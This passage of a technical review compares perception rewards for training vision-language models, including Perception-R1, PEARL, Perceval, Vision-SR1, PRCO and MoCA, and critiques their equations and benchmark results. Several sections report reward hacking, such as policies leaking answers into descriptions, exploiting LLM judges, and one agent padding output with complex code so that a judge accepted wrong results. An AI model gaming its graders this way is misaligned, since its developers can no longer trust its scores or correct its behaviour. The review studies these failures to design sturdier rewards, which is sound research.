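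The plateau has several possible causes. The policy may have reached the limit of what it can perceive, the mild penalty may no longer have much effect, or the remaining flags may be false alarms. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes another possibility, that a policy and its evaluator come to share the same blind spots. The curve would then be flat because neither detects the remaining errors.

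These explanations are hard to separate because the curve comes from the same checker that supplies the penalty. For an independent measure, people could mark the errors in a sample of responses from the start and end of training, then calculate what share Perceval missed at each point. If that share rose, the policy would have shifted towards errors that the checker doesn't detect. The benchmark gains are better evidence against severe hacking than the curve is, but the benchmarks score answers, not the claims that lead to them.

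Wu and colleagues ran such a check on puzzle images whose true content is known, comparing the verdicts of an outside judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with exact verification of the policy's reading. The correlation was about 0.96 for graphs and 0.72 to 0.75 for Sudoku grids. They then trained a model on the graph puzzles with the judge's reward. It read 25.0% of the graphs correctly, compared with 25.4% with an exact perception reward and 22.6% with the outcome reward alone. These puzzles have a single correct transcription, so a judge may do worse on photographs.

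### Cost, coverage and inherited errors

The three methods differ in which mistakes they can catch:

| | Perception-R1 | PEARL | Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions | Questions and answers by GPT-4.1 | Errors marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Scorer during training | A 32B text model | A rule | A 3B or 7B VLM |
| Effect on GRPO | Adds to the reward | Scales the advantage for the whole problem | Lowers the advantage on flagged tokens |
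| Invented segment RG in a solution | Usually missed | Missed | Caught if the checker notices it |
| GE = 10 missing from a solution | Caught if listed | Missed, though the checklist may test it | Missed |

Perception-R1's judge lengthens each training step by 44.5%, from about 107 to 154 seconds. Xiao and colleagues put the total at 167 GPU-hours, which excludes the time when the judge's eight GPUs were idle. With idle time included, the total is 256 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 16 hours). Preparing the visual facts took only 1.1 million generated tokens.

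PEARL needs no judge during training, but the policy has to write a second set of responses. These are short, and PEARL saves time elsewhere by skipping and filtering problems. Zhang and colleagues found that PEARL trained faster than DAPO, but they give no comparison with plain GRPO. Perceval has to write out its reasoning about every response it checks, and Min and colleagues don't report how much compute this takes. But once trained, it can check responses to new images that nobody has annotated.

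Perceval also covers the widest range of false statements, because it starts from the response and not from a list. It shares RLAIF-V's weakness of finding little to flag in a response that says little about the image. Perception-R1 rewards the listed facts but doesn't penalize false statements outside the list, so a solution can state that GE is 10, invent RG, and still earn the full visual reward.

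A longer checklist can lower performance. Zhang and colleagues had a proprietary model describe each image in detail and write a denser checklist from the description. The 7B model trained on this checklist averaged 45.5, compared with 47.9 for the one trained on the original. The extra questions may have been less relevant to the problems, or their answers less accurate, but the experiment did not test these explanations separately.

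Even the shorter checklists do not test perception alone. PEARL's instructions to GPT-4.1 allow questions that need a one-step calculation or work backwards from the known answer. Cho and colleagues found that existing checklists also include questions that are irrelevant to the problem or answerable from its text. They instruct the model that writes their own checklists to exclude all these kinds of question. Perception-R1's facts have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a sample of 99 facts from Geometry3K, 82% came from the figure alone, and the rest required some reasoning or repeated the question. Xiao and colleagues chose Geometry3K over GeoQA+, another geometry dataset, because only 25% of the facts from GeoQA+ came from the figure alone.

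Each method also passes on mistakes from the model that wrote its reference. Xiao and colleagues kept Gemini's solutions only if the final answer was right, but a model can misread a figure and still answer correctly. They checked 100 of the retained samples by hand and found minor errors in four. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The filter also removed the 31% of problems that Gemini got wrong. Some of these probably had hard-to-read figures, so the training data may include too few of the cases where a perception reward would help most.

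If a PEARL checklist contains a wrong answer, a policy that reads the figure correctly gets a lower checklist score, which shrinks its update on the original problem, and the checklist objective trains it towards the mistake. When Perceval wrongly flags a correct phrase, the phrase loses only a tenth of its advantage. But Perceval can also miss errors, either because Gemini missed them in the training data or because the smaller checker failed to learn from Gemini's annotations. The checker and the policy also both start from Qwen2.5-VL, so both may miss a detail that its image encoder loses.

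## Vision-SR1, a model that tests its own descriptions

Perception-R1, PEARL and Perceval all take their references from a stronger proprietary model, but Vision-SR1, by Li and colleagues, doesn't need one. The policy describes the image and then answers the question again from the description alone. If the second answer is right, the policy receives a reward for the description. Training needs only images, questions and known answers, the same data as an outcome reward.

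### Two passes through one model

In the first pass, the policy receives the image and the question. It writes a description c, then its reasoning, then a short final answer a. The prompt requires a description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer. The image stays available during reasoning, so the answer can still depend on details that the description leaves out.

In the second pass, the same model gets the question and the description but not the image. It reasons again and gives a second answer, â. A program compares both answers with the known answer a*:

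$$r_{\text{ans}}=\mathbb{1}[a=a^*]+\alpha\,r_{\text{fmt}},\qquad r_{\text{visual}}=\mathbb{1}[\hat a=a^*]+\alpha\,r_{\text{fmt}}$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The format reward r<sub>fmt</sub> checks the layout of the response, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its weight.

Li and colleagues call the method self-rewarding, but both scores depend on whether the policy's answers match the known answer, so the policy cannot raise its reward by rating its own descriptions highly. Its skill at answering from text still affects the description's score. A sufficient description will score badly if the policy reasons poorly from it, and an insufficient one will score well if the policy guesses well.

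Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) used this test slightly before Vision-SR1, in *Visionary-R1*. They found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward learned to write short, empty reasoning, which was enough to answer the easy training questions. They made the model describe the image first, then had the language model inside the policy answer from the description. A right answer added 0.1 to the reward. Li and colleagues list *Visionary-R1* among methods that rely on external models, although the language model that answered from the description was part of the policy.

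### A false description can pass

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 30 in April and 50 in May, and the question asks by how much sales rose. These are four possible outcomes of the test:

| Description | Second answer | Score for the second answer | Is the description true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "April 30, May 50" | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| "April 40, May 60" | 20 | 1 | No |
| "April 30, May 50" | 10, after a slip in the subtraction | 0 | Yes |
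| "Sales rose by 20" | 20 | 1 | Yes, but it gives neither bar |

In the second row, the policy reads both bars one gridline too high. The errors cancel when it subtracts, so both its answers are right and the response gets the full reward. The program can't detect the error because it never compares the description with the chart.

The slip in the third row is less serious because it is random noise, and averaging over several second answers per description would remove most of it. Averaging would not help with the second row, where a careful reader gets 20 every time. Multiple-choice questions add another source of false passes, since a reader with a useless description still picks the correct answer from four options about a quarter of the time.

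A scorer that sees the image, like the one in *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, could reject the second row.

### Descriptions that state the answer

The fourth row shows answer leakage, in which the policy puts its answer into the description and the second pass only has to copy it. The second answer then matches the first, so the visual reward repeats the outcome reward and adds no information about perception. If every response in a group did this, adding the two rewards would double each score, but GRPO's normalisation would cancel the doubling, and training would be the same as with the outcome reward alone.

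Vision-SR1's reward has no term that penalises leaking the answer into the description, and its prompt does not forbid it. Putting the description before the reasoning gives some protection, because the model can only leak the answer if it can produce it without prior reasoning or works it out within the description. Leakage is therefore probably easiest on simple questions. On some of these it is unavoidable, since an adequate description for "What colour is the car?" has to name the colour.

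Xia and colleagues warn that a model may put its answer in the description, and they add a filtering instruction. *Seeing with You* goes further with a method called PRCO, in which one model plays two roles. As the Observer, it writes a caption for the question. As the Solver, it answers with the help of the caption. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads each question and caption and decides whether the caption gives the answer away. The reward of caption k is

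$$r_k=(1-\text{leak}_k)\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_{k,g}=a^*]$$

where leak<sub>k</sub> is 1 for a leaked answer and 0 otherwise. The Solver answers eight times per caption, so a caption that leads to six right answers earns 0.75, or nothing if it leaks.

Without the leakage checker, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.7, mostly because its WeMath score fell from 50.3 to 44.2. Scores on two other benchmarks rose. This result is weak evidence of how much leakage lowers scores, and it doesn't measure how often Vision-SR1's descriptions leak. The checker also makes PRCO partly dependent on an external verifier.

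Questions can also leak their answers. *CapRL* (2025), which rewards captions when a text-only model can answer questions from them, found that some questions can be answered without a caption, so a caption that doesn't match the image can still earn a high reward. Training on 20,000 examples that included such questions gave an average score 1.1% lower than training on 20,000 filtered ones.

### From one summed reward to two separate ones

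The first version of the Vision-SR1 paper, from 2025, added the visual reward to the outcome reward and used the sum as the GRPO reward for the first response. The latest version, from April 2026, keeps them apart. Li and colleagues argue that a sum gives an entangled signal, because the policy can't tell which pass earned the reward. They therefore compute a separate GRPO advantage for each pass, A<sub>ans</sub> from the answer rewards and A<sub>visual</sub> from the visual rewards. If y<sub>t</sub> are the tokens that the model writes in the first pass and z<sub>t</sub> those it writes in the second, the loss for a batch of B responses is

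$$L_{\text{actor}}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\sum_t A_{\text{ans}}^{(i)}\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t^{(i)}\big)+\sum_t A_{\text{visual}}^{(i)}\log\pi_\theta\big(z_t^{(i)}\big)\right)$$

The two passes count equally, and each has its own KL penalty.

The change matters most when the two answers disagree. The table compares the updates for four responses, leaving out the format reward:

| First answer | Second answer | Summed reward: advantage in the first pass | Separate rewards: advantage in the first pass | Separate rewards: advantage in the second pass |
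|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1.4 | +1 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.4 | −1 | −1 |

### Which tokens the visual reward reaches

The model writes a description in the first pass and receives it as part of the prompt in the second. A policy-gradient update directly adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model generates in response to a prompt, not those of the prompt itself. The second sum in the loss therefore trains the model to answer well from a given description, but does not directly make sufficient descriptions more likely.

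According to these equations, the description gets only the outcome advantage. In the second row of the table, the model could not answer the question from its description, yet the update makes that description more likely (+1). In the third row, the description was good enough for a right answer, yet the update makes it less likely (−1). The summed reward gave both a 0. When all four first answers are right, separate rewards provide no signal for the descriptions, while the sum would still favour the sufficient ones. The change meant to sharpen the perception reward seems to have disconnected it from the description.

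The second sum may even encourage guessing. If a description lacks the fact needed to answer the question, the second pass earns its reward only when the model guesses right, for example through a language shortcut such as inferring the answer from the question's wording.

Other statements by Li and colleagues conflict on whether the visual reward reaches the description. They write that each reward has a clear gradient path to its own component, which would require the visual reward to reach the description. But just after the formulas for the advantages, they assign the outcome advantage to "caption tokens" and the visual advantage to "answer tokens", which agrees with the loss. The abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, titled *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, describes computing the advantages separately but computing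 the loss from the sum of the two rewards. The training code could follow any of these accounts. If it follows the equations, the visual reward can improve descriptions only indirectly, through the parameters that the two passes share.

PRCO avoids the ambiguity, because it compares the four captions for a question with one another and applies the resulting advantages to the captions' own tokens. Its experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore give a better idea of what the sufficiency test can contribute:

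| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5 |
| Updates from captions only | 44.5 |
| Updates from answers only | 48.2 |
| Both (PRCO) | 49.6 |
| Both, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reader | 48.2 |
| Both, with the Solver never seeing the image | 47.7 |

Caption updates added 2.1 points alone and 1.4 points on top of answer updates. By GPT-5.1's classification, PRCO made 39.2% fewer perception errors on WeMath than the untrained model, compared with a 7.6% reduction from outcome-only training.

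The frozen reader did worse than one that trained along with the caption writer. *Seeing with You* suggests that the Solver needs different captions as it learns, so its own results are a better guide for writing them. The frozen reader was no stronger than the policy at the start of training, so this result doesn't show that a more capable outside reader would also do worse.

PRCO is a pure sufficiency test only for the first 40 of its 200 training steps. After that, the Solver also sees the image and can answer correctly despite a poor caption. Giving the Solver the image from the beginning lowered the average to 47.2, apparently because it learned to ignore the captions.

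*Seeing with You* also compared the caption rewards with ratings from GPT-5.5. Given the image, GPT-5.5 rated four captions for each of 200 questions from 1 (erroneous or irrelevant) to 4 (accurate and comprehensive). Among captions for the same question, the ratings and rewards had a rank correlation of 0.51, and they agreed on which of two captions was better in 73.5% of pairs. The reward is informative, but if GPT-5.5's ratings are correct, it misranks about a quarter of the pairs.

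### Results on the same training data

Li and colleagues trained Vision-SR1 for 200 steps on about 47,000 examples from 24 public datasets. About 30% are mathematics, 30% are science and 40% are general questions about images, including charts and maps. As a baseline, they also trained with the outcome reward alone on the same examples.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Vision-SR1 averaged 52.2 over seven benchmarks and outcome-only training averaged 50.7. Li and colleagues also trained a control that describes the image first, as Vision-SR1 does, but gets no visual reward. They trained it for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, though not for their third base model, MiMo-VL-7B:

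| Benchmark | 3B, control | 3B, Vision-SR1 | 7B, control | 7B, Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 40.0 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
| MMMU | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.6 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| VisNumBench | 41.6 | 41.9 | 35.7 | 43.5 |
| MathVerse | 45.1 | 45.8 | 52.6 | 54.5 |
| MATH-Vision | 30.2 | 29.3 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| HallusionBench | 65.8 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| Average | 47.6 | 48.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

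The 7B control scored slightly below plain outcome-only training (50.3 against 50.7), so asking for a description did not help by itself. Without VisNumBench, a test of number sense, the 7B model's gain over the control shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.8.

These results don't show whether separating the rewards helped. The 7B control lacks both the visual reward and the separate losses, so either could explain the difference. Comparing the two versions of the paper doesn't resolve this either. The first version reported 58.8 for Vision-SR1 and 57.4 for outcome-only training at 7 billion parameters, averaged over eight benchmarks. On the seven benchmarks in both versions, Vision-SR1's average fell from 56.2 to 52.2 and the control's from 54.7 to 50.3. Such a large drop in both suggests that the training or evaluation setup also changed.

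The 3B results probably do not test the separate losses. On five of the seven benchmarks, Vision-SR1 and the control both have the same 3B scores in the latest version of the paper as in the first. Only the two mathematics scores differ. Li and colleagues most likely kept the models they had trained with the summed reward and repeated part of the evaluation.

An independent replication found gains of similar size. Yang and colleagues trained two newer models on the same 47,000 examples, once with each method:

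| Model | Outcome reward | Vision-SR1 | PerceptionBench, outcome reward and Vision-SR1 | MMMU, outcome reward and Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.5 | 47.9 | 21.3 → 23.7 | 49.1 → 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.0 | 58.2 | 25.7 → 29.1 | 62.1 → 60.6 |

The second and third columns are averages over seven benchmarks. Vision-SR1 raised the score on PerceptionBench, which tests elementary visual skills, and slightly lowered the score on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge. One would expect this from a reward for perception. However, each method had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

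When Yang and colleagues then increased the weight of the visual reward, the gains were not consistently larger on the benchmarks where better descriptions would have fixed more of the model's errors. They argue that the reward is too indirect because it affects the model's attention to the image only through the words the model writes. They treat Vision-SR1 as rescaling each response's advantage, which is closer to the first version's summed reward than to the separate losses.

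The released models had mixed results in the tests in *Seeing with You*. Vision-SR1-3B averaged 38.8, above an outcome-only model at 38.0, but Vision-SR1-7B scored slightly below its outcome-only counterpart. The outcome-only models had trained on different questions, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues retrained a method with an external verifier on the 47,000 examples. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, trained Perception-R1 on 1,442 geometry problems, so its published scores can't show whether its fact checklist is better or worse than a self-run test. The experiments support the claim that the visual reward adds one to two points to outcome-only training, but not the claim that self-judging matches an outside judge.

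### Text-only skills and cost

The second pass is an exercise in reasoning from text, so Li and colleagues tested whether Vision-SR1 also helps with problems that have no image. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4 | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 17.1 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| GSM8K | 86.0 | 85.5 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 70.8 |

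The first two tests cover many academic subjects and the last two cover mathematics. Training on images lowered the score on MATH-500, and Vision-SR1 halved the drop, though the reason is uncertain. These figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so they presumably come from models trained with the summed reward, which were not updated on second-pass tokens. Training on those tokens might preserve text skills better, but the table doesn't test this possibility.

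The second pass adds fairly little training time. With a 7B model on eight GPUs, 20 training steps took about 10.5 hours with ordinary GRPO and 13 hours with Vision-SR1. That is 24% more, although Li and colleagues describe the overhead as 10–15% in one place and roughly 20% in another. At this rate, the full 200 steps would take about 130 hours instead of 105.

Vision-SR1 mainly saves hardware, because it doesn't need a second model in memory. Li and colleagues estimate that a proprietary judge would more than double the training time, mainly because its provider limits the number of requests. An open judge would occupy at least one of the GPUs. Perception-R1's 32-billion-parameter judge lengthened each training step by 44.5%, though its setup differs from Vision-SR1's in other ways.

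### The language shortcut rate

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model relies less on shortcuts. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the language shortcut rate (LSR):

$$\text{LSR}=\frac{\text{responses with a right answer and a failed description}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the description and the question, and the description fails if Gemini can't reach the known answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and Gemini can reproduce 52 of those 60 answers from the descriptions, the other 8 descriptions fail and the LSR is 8 out of 100, or 8%.

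Li and colleagues call a failed description an "incorrect visual perception", but Gemini is not given the image. The LSR measures whether descriptions are sufficient, so it can miss shortcuts and also count ones that didn't happen. The false description "April 40, May 60" passes and is not counted as a shortcut. If a model reads the chart correctly but writes only "a bar chart of monthly sales", the LSR counts a shortcut even if the model used the image again while reasoning. The rate also depends on accuracy, because a model that answers more questions correctly has more chances to add to the numerator.

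Even so, LSR is a useful test of the training, because the visual reward is supposed to make descriptions sufficient and a lower LSR would be a sign that it does. Li and colleagues report that LSR falls with the reward. For the 7B model, the latest version of the paper reports averages of 9.8% with the reward and 10.1% without it, but the seven columns that should produce these averages have a mean of about 8.7% in both cases. For the 3B model, the columns average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

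The first version of the paper reported a larger drop for the 7B model, from 7.9% to 6.7% over eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | LSR without the visual reward | LSR with the visual reward |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 8.86 | 9.12 |
| MMMU | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| MM-Vet | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| VisNumBench | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| MathVerse | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| MATH-Vision | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| HallusionBench | 0.09 | 0.07 |

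The entries for RealWorldQA and HallusionBench look like fractions, so 0.07 probably means 7%. With that correction, the average over the seven benchmarks other than MathVerse is 9.1% both with and without the reward, so the whole improvement comes from MathVerse. For the 3B model, the first version reported a drop from 7.6% to 5.6%, but its columns as printed average 5.7% without the reward and 5.8% with it.

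At 7 billion parameters, there is little sign that the visual reward made descriptions more sufficient. The latest equations imply that the reward never reached the description tokens, which would explain this result. But that explanation is unproven, because the first version's summed reward did reach them and its LSR also hardly changed outside MathVerse. The descriptions may already have been sufficient for most of the questions the model could answer, leaving the reward little to improve.

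## MoCA, an outside reader that tests the descriptions

In Vision-SR1, the policy reads its own descriptions, and the visual reward may never reach the tokens that describe the image. MoCA (modality-aware credit assignment) instead has a separate text-only model read the descriptions, and uses that model's verdict to adjust the update on the description tokens. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used MoCA to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 questions covering photos, documents, charts and science problems.

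### The blindfolded reader

MoCA prompts the policy to alternate between perception blocks, which list or quote what it finds in the image, and thinking blocks, which contain plans and conclusions. The policy learns this format from the prompt, without example responses. Before training, the format lowers the model's average over nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 49.2.

The reader is Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B. It gets the question and all the perception blocks, but neither the image nor the thinking blocks, and answers the question. The perception reward is

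$$R_P=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the reader's answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The test assumes that most visual questions need only simple reasoning once the facts are in words. So if a strong reader still answers incorrectly, the description is probably at fault.

It also assumes that words can convey what matters in an image, which is doubtful for something like a maze. Yang and colleagues found that they usually can. Four VLMs described images without knowing the question, then answered from their own descriptions. Their average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when they answered from the image. Accuracy can still drop more on particular questions, and *Seeing with You* lists layout, texture and fine spatial relations as details that captions tend to lose.

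A policy could also pass the test by transcribing everything in the image. MoCA therefore penalises perception blocks above a length limit, for example 800 tokens. Wang and colleagues justify the limit with the information bottleneck principle, which favours a description that keeps as little of the image as possible while still predicting the answer. If the principle is taken literally, the ideal description would be the answer itself, so the limit does not prevent answer leakage. In one of their examples, the question is which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. The perception block states that AWS is missing, and the reader only has to repeat it.

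### Splitting the blame within a response

Each response earns its outcome score R<sub>O</sub> plus 0.3 times the perception reward. The advantage is this total minus the group's mean:

$$R=R_O+0.3\,R_P,\qquad A=R-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)$$

The formula does not divide by the standard deviation, so the weight of 0.3 keeps its effect even when all eight answers are right. In Perception-R1, the corresponding weight cancels out.

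If the answer is wrong (R<sub>O</sub> = 0), the perception tokens get a different advantage from the rest of the response:

$$A_{\text{perception}}=\begin{cases}A+0.2\,|A| & \text{if } R_P=1\ \text{(bad thinking)}\\ A-0.2\,|A| & \text{if } R_P=0\ \text{(bad seeing)}\end{cases}$$

Suppose four of eight responses give the right answer with a sufficient description, two give a wrong answer with a sufficient description, and two give a wrong answer with an insufficient description. The mean reward is (4 × 1.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 0) / 8 = 0.725.

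| Response | Total reward | Advantage of thinking tokens | Advantage of perception tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sufficient description | 1.3 | +0.575 | +0.575 |
| Wrong answer, sufficient description | 0.3 | −0.425 | −0.34 |
| Wrong answer, insufficient description | 0 | −0.725 | −0.87 |

In the second row, the description was good, but its tokens still receive four fifths of the penalty. With these settings, the rule only slows the damage that the update does to good perception, although Wang and colleagues write that it prevents this damage.

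Thinking tokens get −0.425 when the reasoning failed despite a good description, but −0.725 when it started from a bad description, even if the reasoning was sound, because the perception reward is part of the total for the whole response. If all eight answers are wrong and only two descriptions pass, the perception tokens in those two responses get +0.27, so the policy can learn to describe images in problems it can't yet solve. But the thinking tokens in the same two responses get +0.225, even though they led to wrong answers.

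Changing the weight on perception tokens does not help without a separate judgment of perception. Wu and colleagues tried this on their graph puzzles, where perception tokens made up about 2% of a response. They gave these tokens half the total weight but kept the outcome reward. The model read 2.2% of the graphs correctly, compared with 22.6% under ordinary GRPO.

### What the perception reward added

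Wang and colleagues trained several versions on the same data. The last column averages all nine benchmarks, including four that the table leaves out.

| Training | V* | InfoVQA | HRBench | MathVista | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 80.7 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 79.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| Outcome and perception rewards, same advantage for all tokens | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
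| Full MoCA | 86.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The perception reward and the split advantages together account for 2.7 of the 8.6 points that MoCA gained over the untrained model. The outcome reward accounts for most of the rest. The largest gain was on SlideVQA, a set of questions about presentation slides, where the score rose from 38.9 to 54.1 with the outcome reward and to 58.3 with full MoCA.

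The perception reward helps most when the answer depends on small details. Without it, the score on V* falls by 6.9 points. That is only about 13 of the benchmark's 191 images, but scores on InfoVQA (reading infographics) and HRBench (high-resolution photos) also fall by more than 4 points each.

Scores on MathVista and MMMU hardly change, and both are slightly higher without the perception reward. Wang and colleagues explain that such tasks usually don't require complex perception, but other evidence makes this doubtful, at least for mathematics. On MathVista, Yang and colleagues found that better descriptions fixed more failures than better reasoning did. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 label Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on three visual mathematics datasets, and it attributed 86.9% of the errors to perception.

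If a problem is too hard for the 14-billion-parameter reader, even a perfect description gets no reward, so the perception reward is a poor measure of perception. Geometric figures are also hard to describe fully in words.

### Checking the reader against people

To measure the reader's reliability, Wang and colleagues drew 979 descriptions at random from the policy's responses. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each description with its question and the known answer, but without the image. They judged whether the text contained all the facts needed to deduce that answer, and were told not to use outside knowledge. Their majority vote was the standard for assessing the reader.

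| Reader's verdict | People: sufficient | People: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 550 | 44 | 594 |
| Insufficient | 90 | 295 | 385 |
| Total | 640 | 339 | 979 |

The reader agreed with the majority on 845 descriptions, or 86.3%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The reader passed 61% of the descriptions and people passed 65%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree 53.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

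$$\kappa=\frac{0.863-0.533}{1-0.533}\approx 0.707$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The reader accepted 44 of the 339 insufficient descriptions (13%), which earned them the reward, and rejected 90 of the 640 sufficient ones (14%). These error rates are nearly equal. The reader made about twice as many false rejections as false acceptances mainly because the sample contained more sufficient descriptions. Wang and colleagues call the reader conservative based on those counts.

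False rejections can considerably harm training. Of the 385 descriptions that the reader rejected, 23% were sufficient. The shield applies only when R<sub>P</sub> is 1, and a false rejection sets R<sub>P</sub> to 0, so the shield cannot protect good descriptions from these mistakes, although Wang and colleagues argue that it does. If the reader wrongly rejected one of the two sufficient descriptions that came with a wrong answer in the earlier example, the advantage of that description's perception tokens would drop from −0.34 to −0.825.

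Averaging several answers per description would reduce this noise. Wu and colleagues tested this on their puzzles, with the policy itself as the reader, and found that sufficiency scores correlated with correct perception at 0.32 to 0.47 using one answer per description and 0.66 to 0.71 using the average of four. When they trained a model on the graph puzzles with the one-answer version, it read 21.8% of the graphs correctly, no better than the 22.6% from the outcome reward alone. MoCA also uses one answer per description, though its reader is much larger.

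### Limits of the human check

The agreement figures cover only judgments of sufficiency, not faithfulness, because neither the reader nor the annotators saw the image. In the earlier bar-chart example, both would accept the false description "April 40, May 60", and this would count as agreement in the table, so kappa could be 1 even if every description contained a false statement.

A model can also judge whether a description is faithful to the image, a check MoCA lacks. *VRIQ* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, has a model judge whether a description correctly reports what is in the image, regardless of whether the final answer is right. The judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86. Photos and long documents may be harder to judge than the benchmark's images.

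The 13% rate of false acceptance may also change during training. Suppose 1% of the descriptions in the sample are vague in a way that lets the reader guess correctly. They barely affect the agreement figure, but each one receives the full perception reward, so training makes them more common. By the end of training, the sample may no longer resemble what the policy writes.

MoCA's reader has an agreement rate of 86.3%, and policies have exploited text-only judges with similar rates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on medical and science questions exploited a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time. Exploitation decreased but did not stop with a judge that agreed 92% of the time.

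A more accurate judge is not always safer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of mathematical answers that were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on a fixed sample. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The risk depended on how often the policy produced the errors that the judge accepted, which overall accuracy does not measure.

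MoCA's reader is harder to exploit than a judge that only approves or rejects, because the reader has to produce the known answer. A convincing description still fails if the reader gets the answer wrong. The reader can get it right through true facts, false ones, a leaked answer or a lucky guess. Repeating the human check on descriptions from late in training, with the image visible, would measure how often each of these happens.

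### Judging the final answer

Many of MoCA's training questions have free-form answers, so the outcome reward also needs a judge. Fixed rules often reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers in a dataset with varied answer formats.

Wang and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B to judge whether the policy's answer and the known answer were equivalent. The policy learned to exploit this judge, which made training less stable. Wang and colleagues don't describe the exploit, but *Gaia2* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent learned to fill its output with complex code that led the judge to accept wrong results. The developers fixed this by adding a style check.

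MoCA's final version uses the same 14-billion-parameter model but makes it follow a written protocol:

1. Classify the known answer as a number, a short phrase, a multiple-choice option or a sentence.
2. Copy out the answer that the policy put in the answer box.
3. Compare the two by the rules for that type. For example, "9.5 million" matches 9,500,000, and the text of the right option without its letter earns only 0.3.
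4. Give a score from 0 to 1.

Some judges in the GLM experiments wrongly accepted the answer "a correct number between 0 and 10". An answer like this should fail at the third step because it contains no single value to compare.

To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues collected 273 difficult answers, 144 right and 129 wrong. Many of the right ones reword the known answer, and many of the wrong ones contain subtle errors. Consistency is the share of answers that received the same verdict in five runs. The last two columns are estimated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

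| Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67.0% | 100% | 10 of 129 | 80 of 144 |
| Plain question to the model | 79.1% | 78.6% | 46 of 129 | 11 of 144 |
| Written protocol | 91.9% | 92.3% | about 18 of 129 | about 4 of 144 |

The plain judge accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, errors that a policy can exploit, while the protocol accepted about 14%. When trained without the perception reward, the policy averaged 57.7 with the protocol and 55.9 with the plain judge, and it scored higher with the protocol on eight of the nine benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the policy found ways to exploit the protocol.

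### A reader that trains with the describer

PRCO, the method in *Seeing with You*, separates seeing from reasoning more cleanly. It compares the Observer's captions only with other captions for the same question, and the Solver's answers only with other answers based on the same caption.

Suppose the Solver answers eight times from each of four captions and gets 6, 4, 2 and 0 right. If no caption leaks the answer, their rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. PRCO subtracts the mean, as MoCA does, so the captions' advantages are +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. To update the Solver, PRCO picks a random caption from those with both right and wrong answers. If it picks the first, then ignoring the format score, the six right answers get +0.25 each and the two wrong ones −0.75 each. The wrong answers lower the first caption's reward, but it still gets a positive update. In MoCA, a sufficient description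 usually gets a negative update when the answer in the same response is wrong.

The fairest baseline is DAPO, because PRCO adopts several of its changes to GRPO. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PRCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.9 | 38.0 | 41.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
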